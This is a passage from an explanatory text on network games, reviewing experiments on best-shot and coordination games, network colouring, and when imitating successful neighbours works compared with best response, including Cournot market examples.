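- The triangle network added a link between B and D, so that B, C and D were all neighbours of one another.
- The branched network had the link between B and D but not the one between C and D, which left B as C's only neighbour.

In some sessions, the students knew the network and their own position. They played 40 rounds. Before each round, the computer formed new groups within pools of ten people and drew a new network and new positions.

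In the best-shot game, A, C and E usually contributed while B and D did not. This pattern is an equilibrium on all three networks, and 87.6% of choices matched it. All five members of a group matched it 37% of the time in the first 20 rounds and 68% of the time in the last 20.

If just B and E had contributed, everyone would still have received the benefit, and the total payoff would have been 400 points instead of 350. But this arrangement is more fragile. On the triangle network, if B fails to contribute, A, B and C all go without the benefit, whereas if A, C and E are the contributors and one of them fails, only that person goes without.

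The outcome agrees with Boncinelli and Pin's prediction that the equilibria with the most contributors survive in the long run if failing to contribute is the more common mistake. The students' mistakes partly fit that condition. In the last 20 rounds, C failed to contribute about a fifth of the time on the line and the triangle network, while B and D contributed needlessly at most about a tenth of the time. But A and E hardly ever failed to contribute.

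Best response alone would also favour A, C and E to some extent. If nobody contributes at first and the five players revise one at a time in random order, A, C and E end up as the contributors with probability 7/15 on the line and on the triangle network. On the branched network this probability is only 1/3, lower than the 2/5 for A, C and D, but the students chose A, C and E there too. Charness and colleagues suggest that people accept a slightly lower total payoff in exchange for protection against one person's failure, and that the symmetry of the drawing may have helped on the branched network.

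In the coordination game, the only equilibrium on the line and the branched network is for nobody to adopt, and 96.1% of choices matched it. On the triangle network, it is also an equilibrium for B, C and D to all adopt. This is the largest equilibrium, and those three players adopted 74% of the time.

That average combines pools that behaved very differently. In the last ten rounds, B, C and D adopted more than 80% of the time in three of the four pools, but only 11% of the time in the fourth. An adopter in the triangle gains about 17 points if both of the others adopt and loses 50 if neither does, so adopting breaks even when each of the others adopts with probability 75%. If adoption in a pool starts a little below this level, its members have a reason to stop, and each one who stops makes adopting less attractive for the rest.

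The students mostly reached the most profitable equilibrium in the coordination game but not in the best-shot game. Charness and colleagues' explanation is that nobody loses when B, C and D start to adopt together, whereas B would lose 50 points by contributing in place of A and C.

### Knowing only the number of neighbours

In other sessions, the students knew only how many neighbours they had and how likely each network was. Galeotti and colleagues predict that in this setting, players with few neighbours contribute and players with many neighbours adopt. The table shows how often students contributed or adopted, by number of neighbours.

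| Game | Probability of the triangle network | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-shot | 20% | 95% | 28% | 1% |
| Best-shot | 80% | 93% | 60% | 10% |
| Coordination | 20% | 2% | 18% | 44% |
| Coordination | 80% | 2% | 31% | 51% |

In the best-shot game, the theory predicts that students with one neighbour contribute, students with three do not, and students with two contribute only when the triangle network is likely. In the triangle network, a student with two neighbours must be C, whose neighbours B and D have three neighbours each and do not contribute. On the other networks, a student with two neighbours is more likely to be linked to someone who has only one neighbour and therefore contributes. In equilibrium, a student with two neighbours has a contributing neighbour with probability 67% when the triangle network is unlikely and 33% when it is likely. At c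 = 0.5, contributing is worthwhile when this probability is below 50%.

Between 84% and 88% of choices matched the prediction. Most exceptions came from students with two neighbours, who had less to lose by choosing wrongly. When the triangle network was likely, their contribution rate rose to 78% in the last ten rounds.

In the coordination game, students with more neighbours adopted more often, but adoption did not last. When the triangle network was 80% likely, there was an equilibrium in which everyone with two or three neighbours adopted, but in the last ten rounds only 4% of students with two neighbours and 15% of those with three did so.

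Charness and colleagues then raised the probability to 95% with 40 new students. Averaged over the whole session, adoption was about as common as when students knew the network for certain. But unlike under certainty, it declined over time, and it collapsed in half of the pools. Even a small doubt about the network seems to have made people cautious once they had seen a few others hold back.

Students adopted more often when the network had more links. In a version with 180 students in groups of 20, Charness and colleagues compared a network of 20 links with two networks of 27. All three had the same two equilibria, one in which nobody adopted and one in which everyone with at least two neighbours did, but the extra links raised the payoff of the better one. On the network with fewer links, 25% of students with two neighbours adopted, and two of the three sessions were heading towards no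 adoption. On the other two networks, about 90% adopted.

It is less clear whether clustering helps. A network is clustered when players' neighbours are also linked to each other. Charness and colleagues tested this with two five-person networks that each had five links. One contained a triangle and the other a ring of four. Students who could profit from adopting did so 71% of the time in the network with the triangle and 64% of the time in the other. But the better equilibrium required three people to adopt together in the triangle and four in the ring, and this difference alone could explain the result.

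Earlier studies, which Charness and colleagues review, also suggested that tight groups help people reach the efficient outcome. In a 1998 experiment by Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus, everyone had two partners. Separate groups of three soon agreed on the action with the highest payoff, while people on a ring of eight eventually settled on the risk-dominant one, as the theory of mistakes predicts for best responders on a ring. However, in *Coordination on Networks* (2013), Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues found that people reached the efficient outcome no more often on a highly clustered network than on a random one, although the researchers' simulations had predicted that clustering would help.

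### Choosing the same colour or a different one

Computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania studied agreement and differentiation by having students colour a network. *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks* (Kearns, Suri and Montfort, 2006) reports on groups of 38 students, each of whom had to pick a different colour from all their neighbours. The students could change colours at any time, and the program offered only as many colours as the network required. The groups succeeded within five minutes in 31 of 38 trials.

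The average times in the table count a failed trial as 300 seconds. Distance is the average number of links between two players. The last column is the number of colour changes needed by a simple computer program that repeatedly picks a player in conflict and gives them a free colour, or a random one if none is free.

| Network | Distance | Average time (seconds) | Trials solved | Changes by the program |
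|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 9.8 | 144 | 5 of 6 | 378 |
| Ring with 5 extra links | 5.6 | 121 | 7 of 7 | 687 |
| Ring with 20 extra links | 3.3 | 66 | 6 of 6 | 8,265 |
| Ring with two hubs | 2.3 | 41 | 7 of 7 | 8,797 |
| Irregular network with hubs | 2.6 | 220 | 2 of 6 | 1,744 |
| Denser irregular network with hubs | 2.1 | 155 | 4 of 6 | 4,703 |

Extra links made the ring easier for people to colour, although each person then had more neighbours to differ from. All the ring networks are two-sided and need only two colours, so once one person's colour is fixed, everyone else's follows. Two stretches of the ring can each alternate correctly and still clash where they meet, and then one of them has to reverse all its colours. The group therefore has to agree on one of two patterns. If the people on one side of the network swapped the names of the colours, the task would be to choose the same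 colour. The extra links help because they connect distant parts of the ring.

Students coloured the ring networks faster when they could see the whole network. But on the irregular networks, all four trials with a full view failed, while six of the eight with a local view succeeded.

Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik (2010), in *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus*, then compared the two tasks directly. They started with a chain of six groups of six players. All members of a group were linked to each other, and one member of each group had a link to the next group. They replaced some of the links within groups with the same number of links to random players. This gave 18 networks with different amounts of rewiring.

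The same 36 students performed both tasks on every network. In the matching task, they all had to choose the same colour out of nine, and in the differing task, each had to choose a different colour from all their neighbours. Each student earned two dollars if the whole group succeeded within three minutes and nothing otherwise. They succeeded in all 18 trials of the differing task and in 17 of the 18 trials of the matching task. Rewiring made the matching task faster and the differing task slower.

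Tight groups make matching harder because each group quickly agrees on its own colour. A member with links to other groups then sees five groupmates with the group's colour and at most two outsiders with another. Someone who follows the majority keeps the group's colour, so on the original chain, a stalemate between groups can end only if somebody goes against the majority of their neighbours. In one trial on this chain, two halves of the population kept different colours for a long time before one half switched, and in another trial, time ran out. Random links expose more people to the other colours and make such stalemates less likely.

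Tight groups help in the differing task. The six members of a group need six different colours, and they can all see one another as they choose. The groups hardly interfere with each other, because the only other requirement is that linked members of neighbouring groups differ. After rewiring, a change that removes one conflict can create another in a distant part of the network, and some people have more neighbours than before. Breaking up the groups may also reduce the number of colours a network needs, and players would then have had fewer to choose from, because the program offered only that number.

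Judd and colleagues reproduced the opposite effects in a simulation in which players chose the colour with the fewest immediate conflicts, so the effects can arise even if people think the same way in both tasks. In the ring experiments, shortcuts helped when neighbours had to choose different colours because that task was really one of agreement.

### Conflict over who gives way

The equilibria of the best-shot game favour different people, so players have a reason to care which one the group reaches, unlike in games where everyone gets the same reward. *Behavioral Conflict and Fairness in Social Networks*, by Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik, describes a second experiment with 36 students that introduced this kind of inequality. Each student could be a king or a pawn and could switch at any time during a two-minute game. A pawn earned 50 cents a minute. A king earned a dollar a minute, but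 nothing while a neighbour was also a king.

In equilibrium, the kings form a maximal independent set, as contributors do in the best-shot game, but kings earn more than their neighbours, while contributors earn less. On the chain of tight groups, the students spent so much time in conflict that they earned less on average than they would have if everyone had always been a pawn. Networks with more clustering had more conflict.

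In another set of games, kings could share their income with their neighbours. They gave away about 20% on average for most of the game, and the total payoff rose on all 19 networks. Students who earned less than their neighbours also spent more time in conflicts they had started. Judd and colleagues conclude that people used conflict to protest against unfairness. But a payment from a king also makes it more profitable to be a pawn, so it would reduce conflict even among people who cared only about their own earnings.

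Unequal roles also appeared in a 2012 experiment by Rosenkranz and Weitzel, which Charness and colleagues describe. People in networks of four chose how much to contribute, as in the model of continuous effort. They struggled to reach an equilibrium, but when they did, the people who contributed nothing had at least two neighbours who contributed the full amount. This again gave them some protection if one neighbour failed to contribute. As in the best-shot experiments, people with fewer neighbours contributed more.

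### How closely people follow best response

Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, found that 96% of individual decisions in a coordination game on networks were best responses. Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, found that more than 92% of decisions were best responses in a game where 20 people all interacted with one another for 200 rounds.

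Lim and Neary's players belonged to two groups, one that preferred action a and one that preferred action b. In one version, the 11 players who preferred a did better choosing it if at least nine of the other 19 players did, while the nine who preferred b did better choosing a only if at least 13 others did. The best response to the same state could therefore differ between the groups, which makes it easier to tell best response apart from following the crowd.

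In ordinary coordination games, best response and imitation are hard to separate. If all of someone's neighbours choose blue, best response, imitation and conformity all lead to blue. Someone who repeats their last choice also counts as a best responder once the population has settled.

Habit seems to affect people's choices. Gaisbauer, Strandburg-Peshkin and Giese (2022), in *Local majority-with-inertia rule can explain global consensus dynamics*, recruited 2,394 people online and placed them in 342 groups of seven. Each group had 50 rounds to agree on blue or yellow, for a bonus that shrank every round, and members saw only their neighbours' last choices. Those without a reward for a particular colour tended to follow the majority of their neighbours but also to keep their own previous colour. Groups of simulated players who did the same behaved similarly. Some inertia also helps to prevent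 the cycles that can arise when everyone chooses at once. Antonioni and colleagues also found that people did not use pure best response, and their simulations matched the experiment only with the rule that people had used.

The experiments also test what the theory assumes about mistakes, meaning deviations from best response. Mäs and Nax found that people deviated less often when deviating lowered their payoff more, as log-linear choice assumes. In Lim and Neary's data, deviations depended on the payoff from the best response but not on the payoff from deviating. Under log-linear choice, both should matter, because the probability of a deviation depends on the difference between them. Deviations also became rarer over time, whereas the standard models keep their probability constant.

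Some deviations were deliberate. Lim and Neary's participants said afterwards that they had sometimes chosen the worse action to show they were unhappy with the current state. In the 2006 colouring experiments, students who had no conflict with their neighbours created one on 181 occasions, and many said they did this to get the group out of a deadlock. A model in which each deviation is an independent accident leaves out such attempts to move the whole population.

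### Whether people could have imitated

Proportional imitation requires people to know what a neighbour earned. In the matching and differing tasks of 2010, everyone earned the same amount, so nobody had a more successful neighbour to copy. Lim and Neary report that Mäs and Nax did not tell participants what others earned. Charness and colleagues showed students their own payoff and their neighbours' choices, but not their neighbours' payoffs.

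In the best-shot game, however, students could work out all the information they needed to imitate their neighbours. A contributor earned 50 points and knew that any non-contributing neighbour had earned 100. The mean-field approximation predicts that if all the students had followed proportional imitation after every round, a starting share of 60% contributors would have fallen below 1% within ten rounds. Instead, C's contribution rate on the line rose from 53% in the first 20 rounds to 81% in the last 20, so the students were clearly not imitating their more successful neighbours.

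Participants also knew the payoff rule, which gave them little reason to imitate. People may be more inclined to copy a neighbour when they do not know why that neighbour is doing well, but these experiments did not create that situation.

The coordination game gives a weaker test. When B, C and D adopt on the triangle network, B earns 67 points and A, who has no other neighbour, earns 50 by staying out. An imitator in A's position might copy B and would then earn only 33. The students in positions A and E stayed out 96% of the time. But A could not see whether C and D had adopted, and so did not know that B was doing well.

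A direct test would keep people in fixed positions, show each of them one neighbour's action and payoff, and let them discover the payoff rule. Testing the predictions about hubs and tipping points would also require much larger groups than those of Charness and colleagues, which had at most 20 people.

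## When copying a more successful neighbour is a sound way to decide

Imitation is more useful to people who don't know how their payoffs depend on others' choices. Most participants in the network experiments did know this, but a newcomer to a village may not know why one farm does better than another. The newcomer can still plant what the more successful farmer plants.

Someone who copies a more successful neighbour assumes that the action would bring a similar payoff in their own position, and that copying it won't remove what made it successful.

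### Testing the assumptions on five people

The table shows cases in which one of the five friends imitates a neighbour while the others keep their actions. Here, c = 0.5 in both games and alpha = 0.3 in the coordination game.

| Game | Taking action 1 at first | Who copies whom | Copier's payoff | Payoff of the person copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Ann, Eve, Bob, Cindy | Dan copies Ann and adopts | 0 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.4 |
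| Coordination | Ann, Bob, Cindy | Dan copies Ann and adopts | 0 → −0.2 | 0.1 → 0.4 |
| Coordination | Ann, Bob, Cindy | Bob copies Eve and stops | −0.2 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Best-shot | Ann, Eve | Ann copies Bob and stops | 0.5 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| Best-shot | Eve | Eve copies Bob and stops | 0.5 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Best-shot | Ann, Bob | Bob copies Eve and stops | 0.5 → 1 | 1 → 0 |

In the coordination game, a player who copies an adopting neighbour adds alpha to that neighbour's payoff, increasing the success that prompted the copying. But the copier may earn less than the neighbour, because an adopter's payoff depends on how many of their own neighbours adopt. If the copier has fewer adopting neighbours, they earn alpha less for each one they lack, so players with few neighbours can lose by copying hubs.

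Copying a non-adopter carries no such risk. A non-adopter earns 0 in every position, and imitators stop adopting only when adopting earns them less than that. But when they stop, the payoff of each neighbour who still adopts falls by alpha.

In the best-shot game, a non-contributor earns 1 if at least one neighbour contributes. If a contributor copies a non-contributing neighbour, that neighbour loses the benefit unless another of their neighbours contributes. The copier keeps the benefit only if one of their own neighbours contributes.

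Copying can still help the copier while contributors are common. Suppose everyone has four neighbours, and a contributor copies one who does not contribute. The copier saves c, but loses the benefit of 1 if none of the other three neighbours contributes. Under the mean-field approximation, the expected gain is

c − (1 − ρ)³

With c = 0.5, this is positive as long as more than about 21% of the population contributes. If half contribute at first and a tenth revise their choices each round, copying helps imitators on average for about 27 rounds and harms them after that. Imitators can't notice the change, because they see the same payoffs before and after it.

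Copying does less damage when each copier is only one of many partners. Cooper, Dyer and Mohanaraj (2011), in *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs*, studied proportional imitation in the snowdrift game. They proved that on a ring, where each player has two partners, all players soon take the same action for almost all payoffs. When everyone plays with everyone else, both actions usually stay in use for a time that grows exponentially with the population. Having many partners does not help in the same way in the best-shot game, because a single contributor can provide the whole benefit for everybody and still earn less than the others.

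### The case for imitation

Schlag makes the strongest case for imitation. He looks for a rule that never lowers a person's expected payoff, as long as each action offers everyone the same unknown odds.

Such a rule can only switch to an action that the person has just observed, because an unobserved action might be the worst one available. This holds even when the person has just received the lowest possible payoff, since that may have been bad luck and an unobserved action might always give that payoff.

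The rule must also cope with luck in the payoffs it compares. Suppose two people use different actions, earn x and y, and observe each other. Schlag proves that the probability that the first switches, minus the probability that the second does, must equal

s × (y − x)

for some constant s that is not negative. Averaged over good and bad luck, this difference in switching probabilities is s times the difference in expected payoffs, which can be called d. Since a switch changes the expected payoff by d in one direction or the other, the pair's expected gain is s × d², which is never negative. The largest possible s is 1 divided by the range of possible payoffs.

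In the earlier example of a safe and a risky action, safe players switched with probability 0.27 and risky players with probability 0.22. The difference of 0.05 equals the difference in expected payoffs, and the expected gain for the pair is 0.05², or 0.0025.

Several rules achieve the largest s. Under one of them, a person ignores the other person's payoff and is more likely to copy the lower their own payoff is. Proportional imitation is the only one under which people never copy someone who did worse, and it also leads to the least switching.

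Ania mentions that imitation also saves the effort of gathering and processing information, and Schlag cites models in which the people being observed may know more. But Schlag also points out that best response is the best rule for someone with full information about the game and everyone's current actions, so the case for proportional imitation depends on people lacking some of that information.

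A network game violates the assumption that an action has the same payoff distribution for everyone, and the distribution also changes as neighbours revise their choices. Observing only nearby people is not itself a problem, because Schlag's result covers people on a circle who each observe someone close to them.

Unequal degrees cause a further problem, because Schlag assumes that the two people in any pair are equally likely to observe each other. In a star with ten outer players, each outer player always looks at the centre, while the centre looks at each outer player only a tenth of the time. Suppose the outer players use the risky action, which is better here, and the centre uses the safe one. If everyone revises, 2.2 outer players on average switch to the safe action, while the centre switches to the risky one with probability 0.27. The expected total payoff falls by about 0.1, even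 though each action offers everyone the same odds.

### Changing the names of the actions

Whether people need to match or to differ can depend on how they name their actions. When two cars meet on an east–west road, the drivers are safe if both keep left, which puts one on the north side and the other on the south. A driver who copies "keep left" from the oncoming car avoids a crash, but copying "take the north side" would cause one.

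The same relabelling works for anti-coordination games on any two-sided network. Suppose the five friends are nonconformists, and each earns 1 for every neighbour who dresses differently. Let plan A mean formal dress for Ann and Eve and casual dress for Bob, Cindy and Dan, and let plan B mean the reverse. Two neighbours dress differently exactly when they follow the same plan, so the anti-coordination game in outfits is a coordination game in plans. If formal dress were more rewarding than casual dress, the two sides would prefer different plans, but everyone would still gain from following the same plan as their neighbours.

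Imitation can lead to different choices under the two descriptions, but best response can't, because the player compares the payoffs of the same two outfits either way. If everyone follows plan A, Ann and Eve earn 3 each and the others earn 2. People who copy plans change nothing, since everyone already follows the same one. But if Bob copies outfits, he may see that Ann earns more and dress formally too. His payoff then falls from 2 to 0, because he now matches both of his friends.

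The best-shot game can be relabelled too. Let plan A now mean driving for Ann and Eve and staying at home for the others. Bob does best to follow plan A if at least one of his friends does, and Ann does best to follow it if all three of hers do. Each is therefore more inclined to follow plan A when more friends do. The game has two equilibria, one in which everyone follows plan A and one in which everyone follows plan B.

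This argument, which renames the actions on one side, is derived from the payoffs and goes beyond what Bramoullé shows. Bramoullé relates anti-coordination to coordination in two other ways. First, on the same network, the potential of an anti-coordination game is the negative of the potential of a matching coordination game, so the best states for one are the worst for the other. Second, the potential of an anti-coordination game equals the potential it would have if everyone were linked, plus the potential of a coordination game among the pairs who are not linked, so wanting to differ from one's neighbours resembles wanting to match everyone else.

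Relabelling cannot remove all anti-coordination from other networks. In a triangle, renaming one player's actions turns two links into coordination links but leaves the third as an anti-coordination link. A network's frustration is the smallest number of anti-coordination links that relabelling can leave.

Whether imitation fails in anti-coordination games, as Cimini suspects, depends on what players copy. On a two-sided network, copying a neighbour's outfit can fail when copying the neighbour's plan for choosing one would work.

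### Imitation among competing firms

Imitators can also drive one another's profits to zero in markets. In Antoine Cournot's model of competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. *Imitation* (Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler, 2003) uses a market with three firms, no production costs and a price of 120 minus total output. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 30 and earns 900, at a price of 30. If each produces 40, the price is zero and no firm earns anything. This is the competitive, or Walrasian, outcome, in which each firm acts as if its output had no effect on the price.

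| Outputs | Profit of a firm producing 30 | Profit of a firm producing 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30 | 900 | – |
| 30, 30, 40 | 600 | 800 |
| 30, 40, 40 | 300 | 400 |
| 40, 40, 40 | – | 0 |

A firm that raises its output from 30 to 40 always lowers its own profit, from 900 to 800, from 600 to 400, or from 300 to 0, depending on how many rivals already produce 40. But it lowers its rivals' profits even more, so it earns more than any rival still producing 30. Firms that copy the most successful competitor therefore end up at 40. If one firm then cuts its output to 30, it earns 300 instead of 0, but the others earn 400, so they have no reason to copy it.

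Vega Redondo (1996) proved in *The evolution of walrasian behavior* (a working paper, published in *Econometrica* in 1997) that firms that tend to copy success and occasionally experiment all choose the competitive output in the long run. Schipper (2001) extended this result in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* to a broader class of games, including those in which people share a common resource.

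As in the best-shot game, the successful firm benefits from what the copier is currently doing. A firm producing 40 earns 800 because its rivals produce less, which keeps the price up. A rival that copies it pushes the price down and earns only 400. Customers gain from the lower price, so the outcome is bad for the firms but not necessarily for society.

Friedman, Huck and colleagues note that imitation uses more of the available information than learning only from one's own payoffs, but doesn't necessarily use it better. In theory, imitation can lead firms to the competitive outcome, but *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2010) shows that this result fails if firms' costs differ even slightly. Every outcome in which all firms choose the same output then occurs some of the time in the long run. In the paper's experiments, however, the competitive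 outcome still predicted behaviour well.

### Hard to beat but not always well off

An imitator who earns a low payoff may still keep up with an opponent. In *Once Beaten, Never Again*, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012) study two players who repeatedly play a symmetric game, which offers both players the same actions and payoffs. One player copies the other's last action whenever the other earned more. The opponent knows this and can plan as far ahead as they like.

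In any symmetric game with two actions, an opponent's total lead over an imitator cannot exceed the largest payoff difference possible in one round. To get ahead, the opponent must use the action that earns more when the two players choose differently. The imitator then copies that action and keeps it, because the other action can't earn more against it.

The best-shot game between two linked players is such a game. Suppose c = 0.5, one player contributes in the first round, and their opponent never contributes.

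| Over 100 rounds | Player's total | Opponent's total | Opponent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player imitates | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The player best responds | 50 | 100 | 50 |

The imitator stops contributing after the first round, and neither player earns anything after that. The best responder keeps contributing and falls further behind the opponent every round, but earns 100 times as much as the imitator. Imitation is the better rule for someone who only wants to avoid losing to the opponent, but a poor one for someone who wants the benefit.

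The limit on the opponent's lead also holds in many two-player games with more actions. In a market with two firms and the same price rule as before, suppose the opponent produces x and the imitator y. The opponent's lead in that round is

x × (120 − x) − y × (120 − y)

Each output q has a score of q(120 − q), and the firm with the higher score earns more. Whenever the opponent gets ahead, the imitator copies the higher-scoring output. To get ahead again, the opponent has to find an even higher score, so its total lead can't exceed the difference between the highest possible score and the imitator's first one. An output of 60 has the highest score, and if both firms produce that much, the price is zero. The opponent can therefore keep beating the imitator only by moving both firms towards the competitive outcome.

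*Unbeatable Imitation*, an earlier paper by the same economists, proves that in games with finitely many actions, an opponent's winnings against an imitator can grow without limit only if comparing the players' payoffs gives a pattern like rock-paper-scissors. In such a pattern, every action in some set loses to another. Duersch and colleagues began this work after an experiment in which people played a two-firm market game against computer programs. On average, the people easily beat every program except the one that imitated the more successful player.

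Duersch and colleagues also cite a result by Schipper that imitators earn more than best responders when they compete in the same Cournot market. Suppose an imitator produces 60. The best response is 30, which gives the imitator a profit of 1,800 and the best responder 900. The imitator sees nobody doing better and stays at 60. In the Nash equilibrium, both firms would produce 40 and earn 1,600. The imitator gains because the other firm responds by producing less, and two imitators who both produced 60 would earn nothing.

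The limit does not hold on networks. In the coordination game among seven friends, Fred sometimes copies Eve, but she earns at least 0.4 more than him in every round, so her total lead grows forever.

### Trying unused actions

One possible remedy is for people to occasionally try an action that nobody around them is using. This achieves little if they return to imitation straight afterwards. Suppose everyone in the best-shot game has nine neighbours, c is 0.5, and players who revise try their other action 1% of the time and otherwise imitate. Under the mean-field approximation, about 2% of players contribute and the average payoff is 0.17, compared with 0.87 under best response in an equilibrium at the same average degree. The gain is small because new contributors soon see neighbours who earn more and copy them.

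The remedy works much better if people compare the trial with their own previous payoff. A player who earned 0 and tries contributing gets 1 − c, so they continue. A contributor who tries stopping goes back if the benefit disappears. If one person experiments while everybody else waits, each change that a player keeps raises that player's payoff. It therefore raises the potential, and the population eventually reaches an equilibrium. No one needs to know the payoff rule or observe a neighbour.

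Trials can lower payoffs. In equilibrium, a contributor who tests stopping loses 1 − c for a round, and some neighbours may lose the benefit too. Schlag requires that a rule never lower the expected payoff, which rules out such trials and so any chance of discovering an action that nobody uses. Schlag suggests that proportional imitation can still be useful while people gather the information that a more elaborate rule needs.

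### Copying people in the same position

People can also choose more carefully whom to copy. Ann and Eve have the same three friends and don't know each other, so if Ann copies Eve, she earns what Eve earned without affecting Eve's payoff. Bob, Cindy and Dan are also in the same position as one another.

Suppose the five commuters use proportional imitation, but switch one at a time and copy only people with the same friends. If only Eve drives, Ann may copy her, which is also Ann's best response. Every switch now benefits the person who makes it, and 30 of the 32 possible starting states lead to an equilibrium. The two exceptions are the state in which nobody drives and the state in which everybody drives, because there is then no other action to copy.

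Few people on a large network have the same neighbours as someone else, but many share a role, such as buyer or seller. Schlag shows that the case for proportional imitation extends to two populations whose members meet at random, if people copy only within their own population. The guarantee applies as long as the other population keeps its current actions.

Apesteguia and colleagues conclude that whom people imitate matters more than how they imitate. In their model, firms that copy rivals in their own market end up at the competitive output of 40, while firms that copy those in the same role in other markets end up at the Nash equilibrium output of 30. A firm that deviates from this equilibrium by producing 40 earns 800, which is more than the 600 its rivals earn but less than the 900 its counterparts in other markets earn.

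They tested this with 162 participants, who played 60 rounds in groups of three. Each person kept one of three roles, but the groups changed every round. The researchers did not explain the payoff rule, so participants had more reason to imitate than those in the network experiments. They could choose outputs of 20, 23, 30, 36 or 40.

| Whom participants could observe | Average output | Choices that copied an observed action |
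|---|---|---|
| Their own group | 32.96 | 66.5% |
| People in the same role in other groups | 30.32 | 58.3% |
| Both | 31.71 | 73.1% |

The averages follow the predicted order, and the differences are statistically significant. When participants copied an action they had observed, they chose the most successful one 75% to 89% of the time. They were also more likely to imitate when the difference in payoffs was larger, as in proportional imitation.

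People who observed others in the same role produced an average of 30.32, much closer to 30 than to 40. This is weak evidence that copying people in the same role leads to equilibrium, because choosing among the five outputs at random would give an average of 29.8, and individual outputs varied almost as much as random choices would. The experiment gives stronger evidence that observing rivals raises output.

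### Copying rules instead of actions

People could also copy a rule that depends on their own situation, such as "drive unless a friend is driving". Ann and Bob can both follow this rule and still behave differently. If all five commuters follow it and revise their choices one at a time, they reach an equilibrium.

But the conditional rule may not survive if people judge rules by their payoffs. Suppose Ann and Eve follow it while Bob, Cindy and Dan follow the rule "never drive". Ann and Eve then drive and earn 0.5 each, while the other three earn 1 each. If Ann and Eve copy the more successful rule, nobody drives. A conditional rule can suit different positions, but copying someone else's rule can remove the contributions that made that rule successful.

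Rules are also harder to observe than actions. A friend who stays at home may do so every day or only when someone else drives. Ann can tell which only by seeing what the friend does on a day when nobody else drives.

Relative best response combines imitation and best response. A player considers only the actions that some of their neighbours are using and chooses the one that would give the highest payoff in the player's own position. If players can also keep their current action, Ann and Eve keep driving in their equilibrium, since neither would gain by stopping.

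This rule also corrects both mistakes that imitators can make when Ann, Bob and Cindy have the file-sharing program. Eve installs it even though none of her friends earned more than she did, and Dan doesn't install it even though Ann is doing well.

Relative best response can still fail in the best-shot game. Suppose four people stand in a row and all but the fourth contribute. The third sees that the fourth doesn't contribute and stops, relying on the second. The second then stops too, relying on the first. The third and fourth now go without the benefit, and neither can consider contributing because neither has a neighbour who contributes.

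Players in the coordination game don't face this problem, because adopting is worthwhile only for those who already have adopting neighbours.
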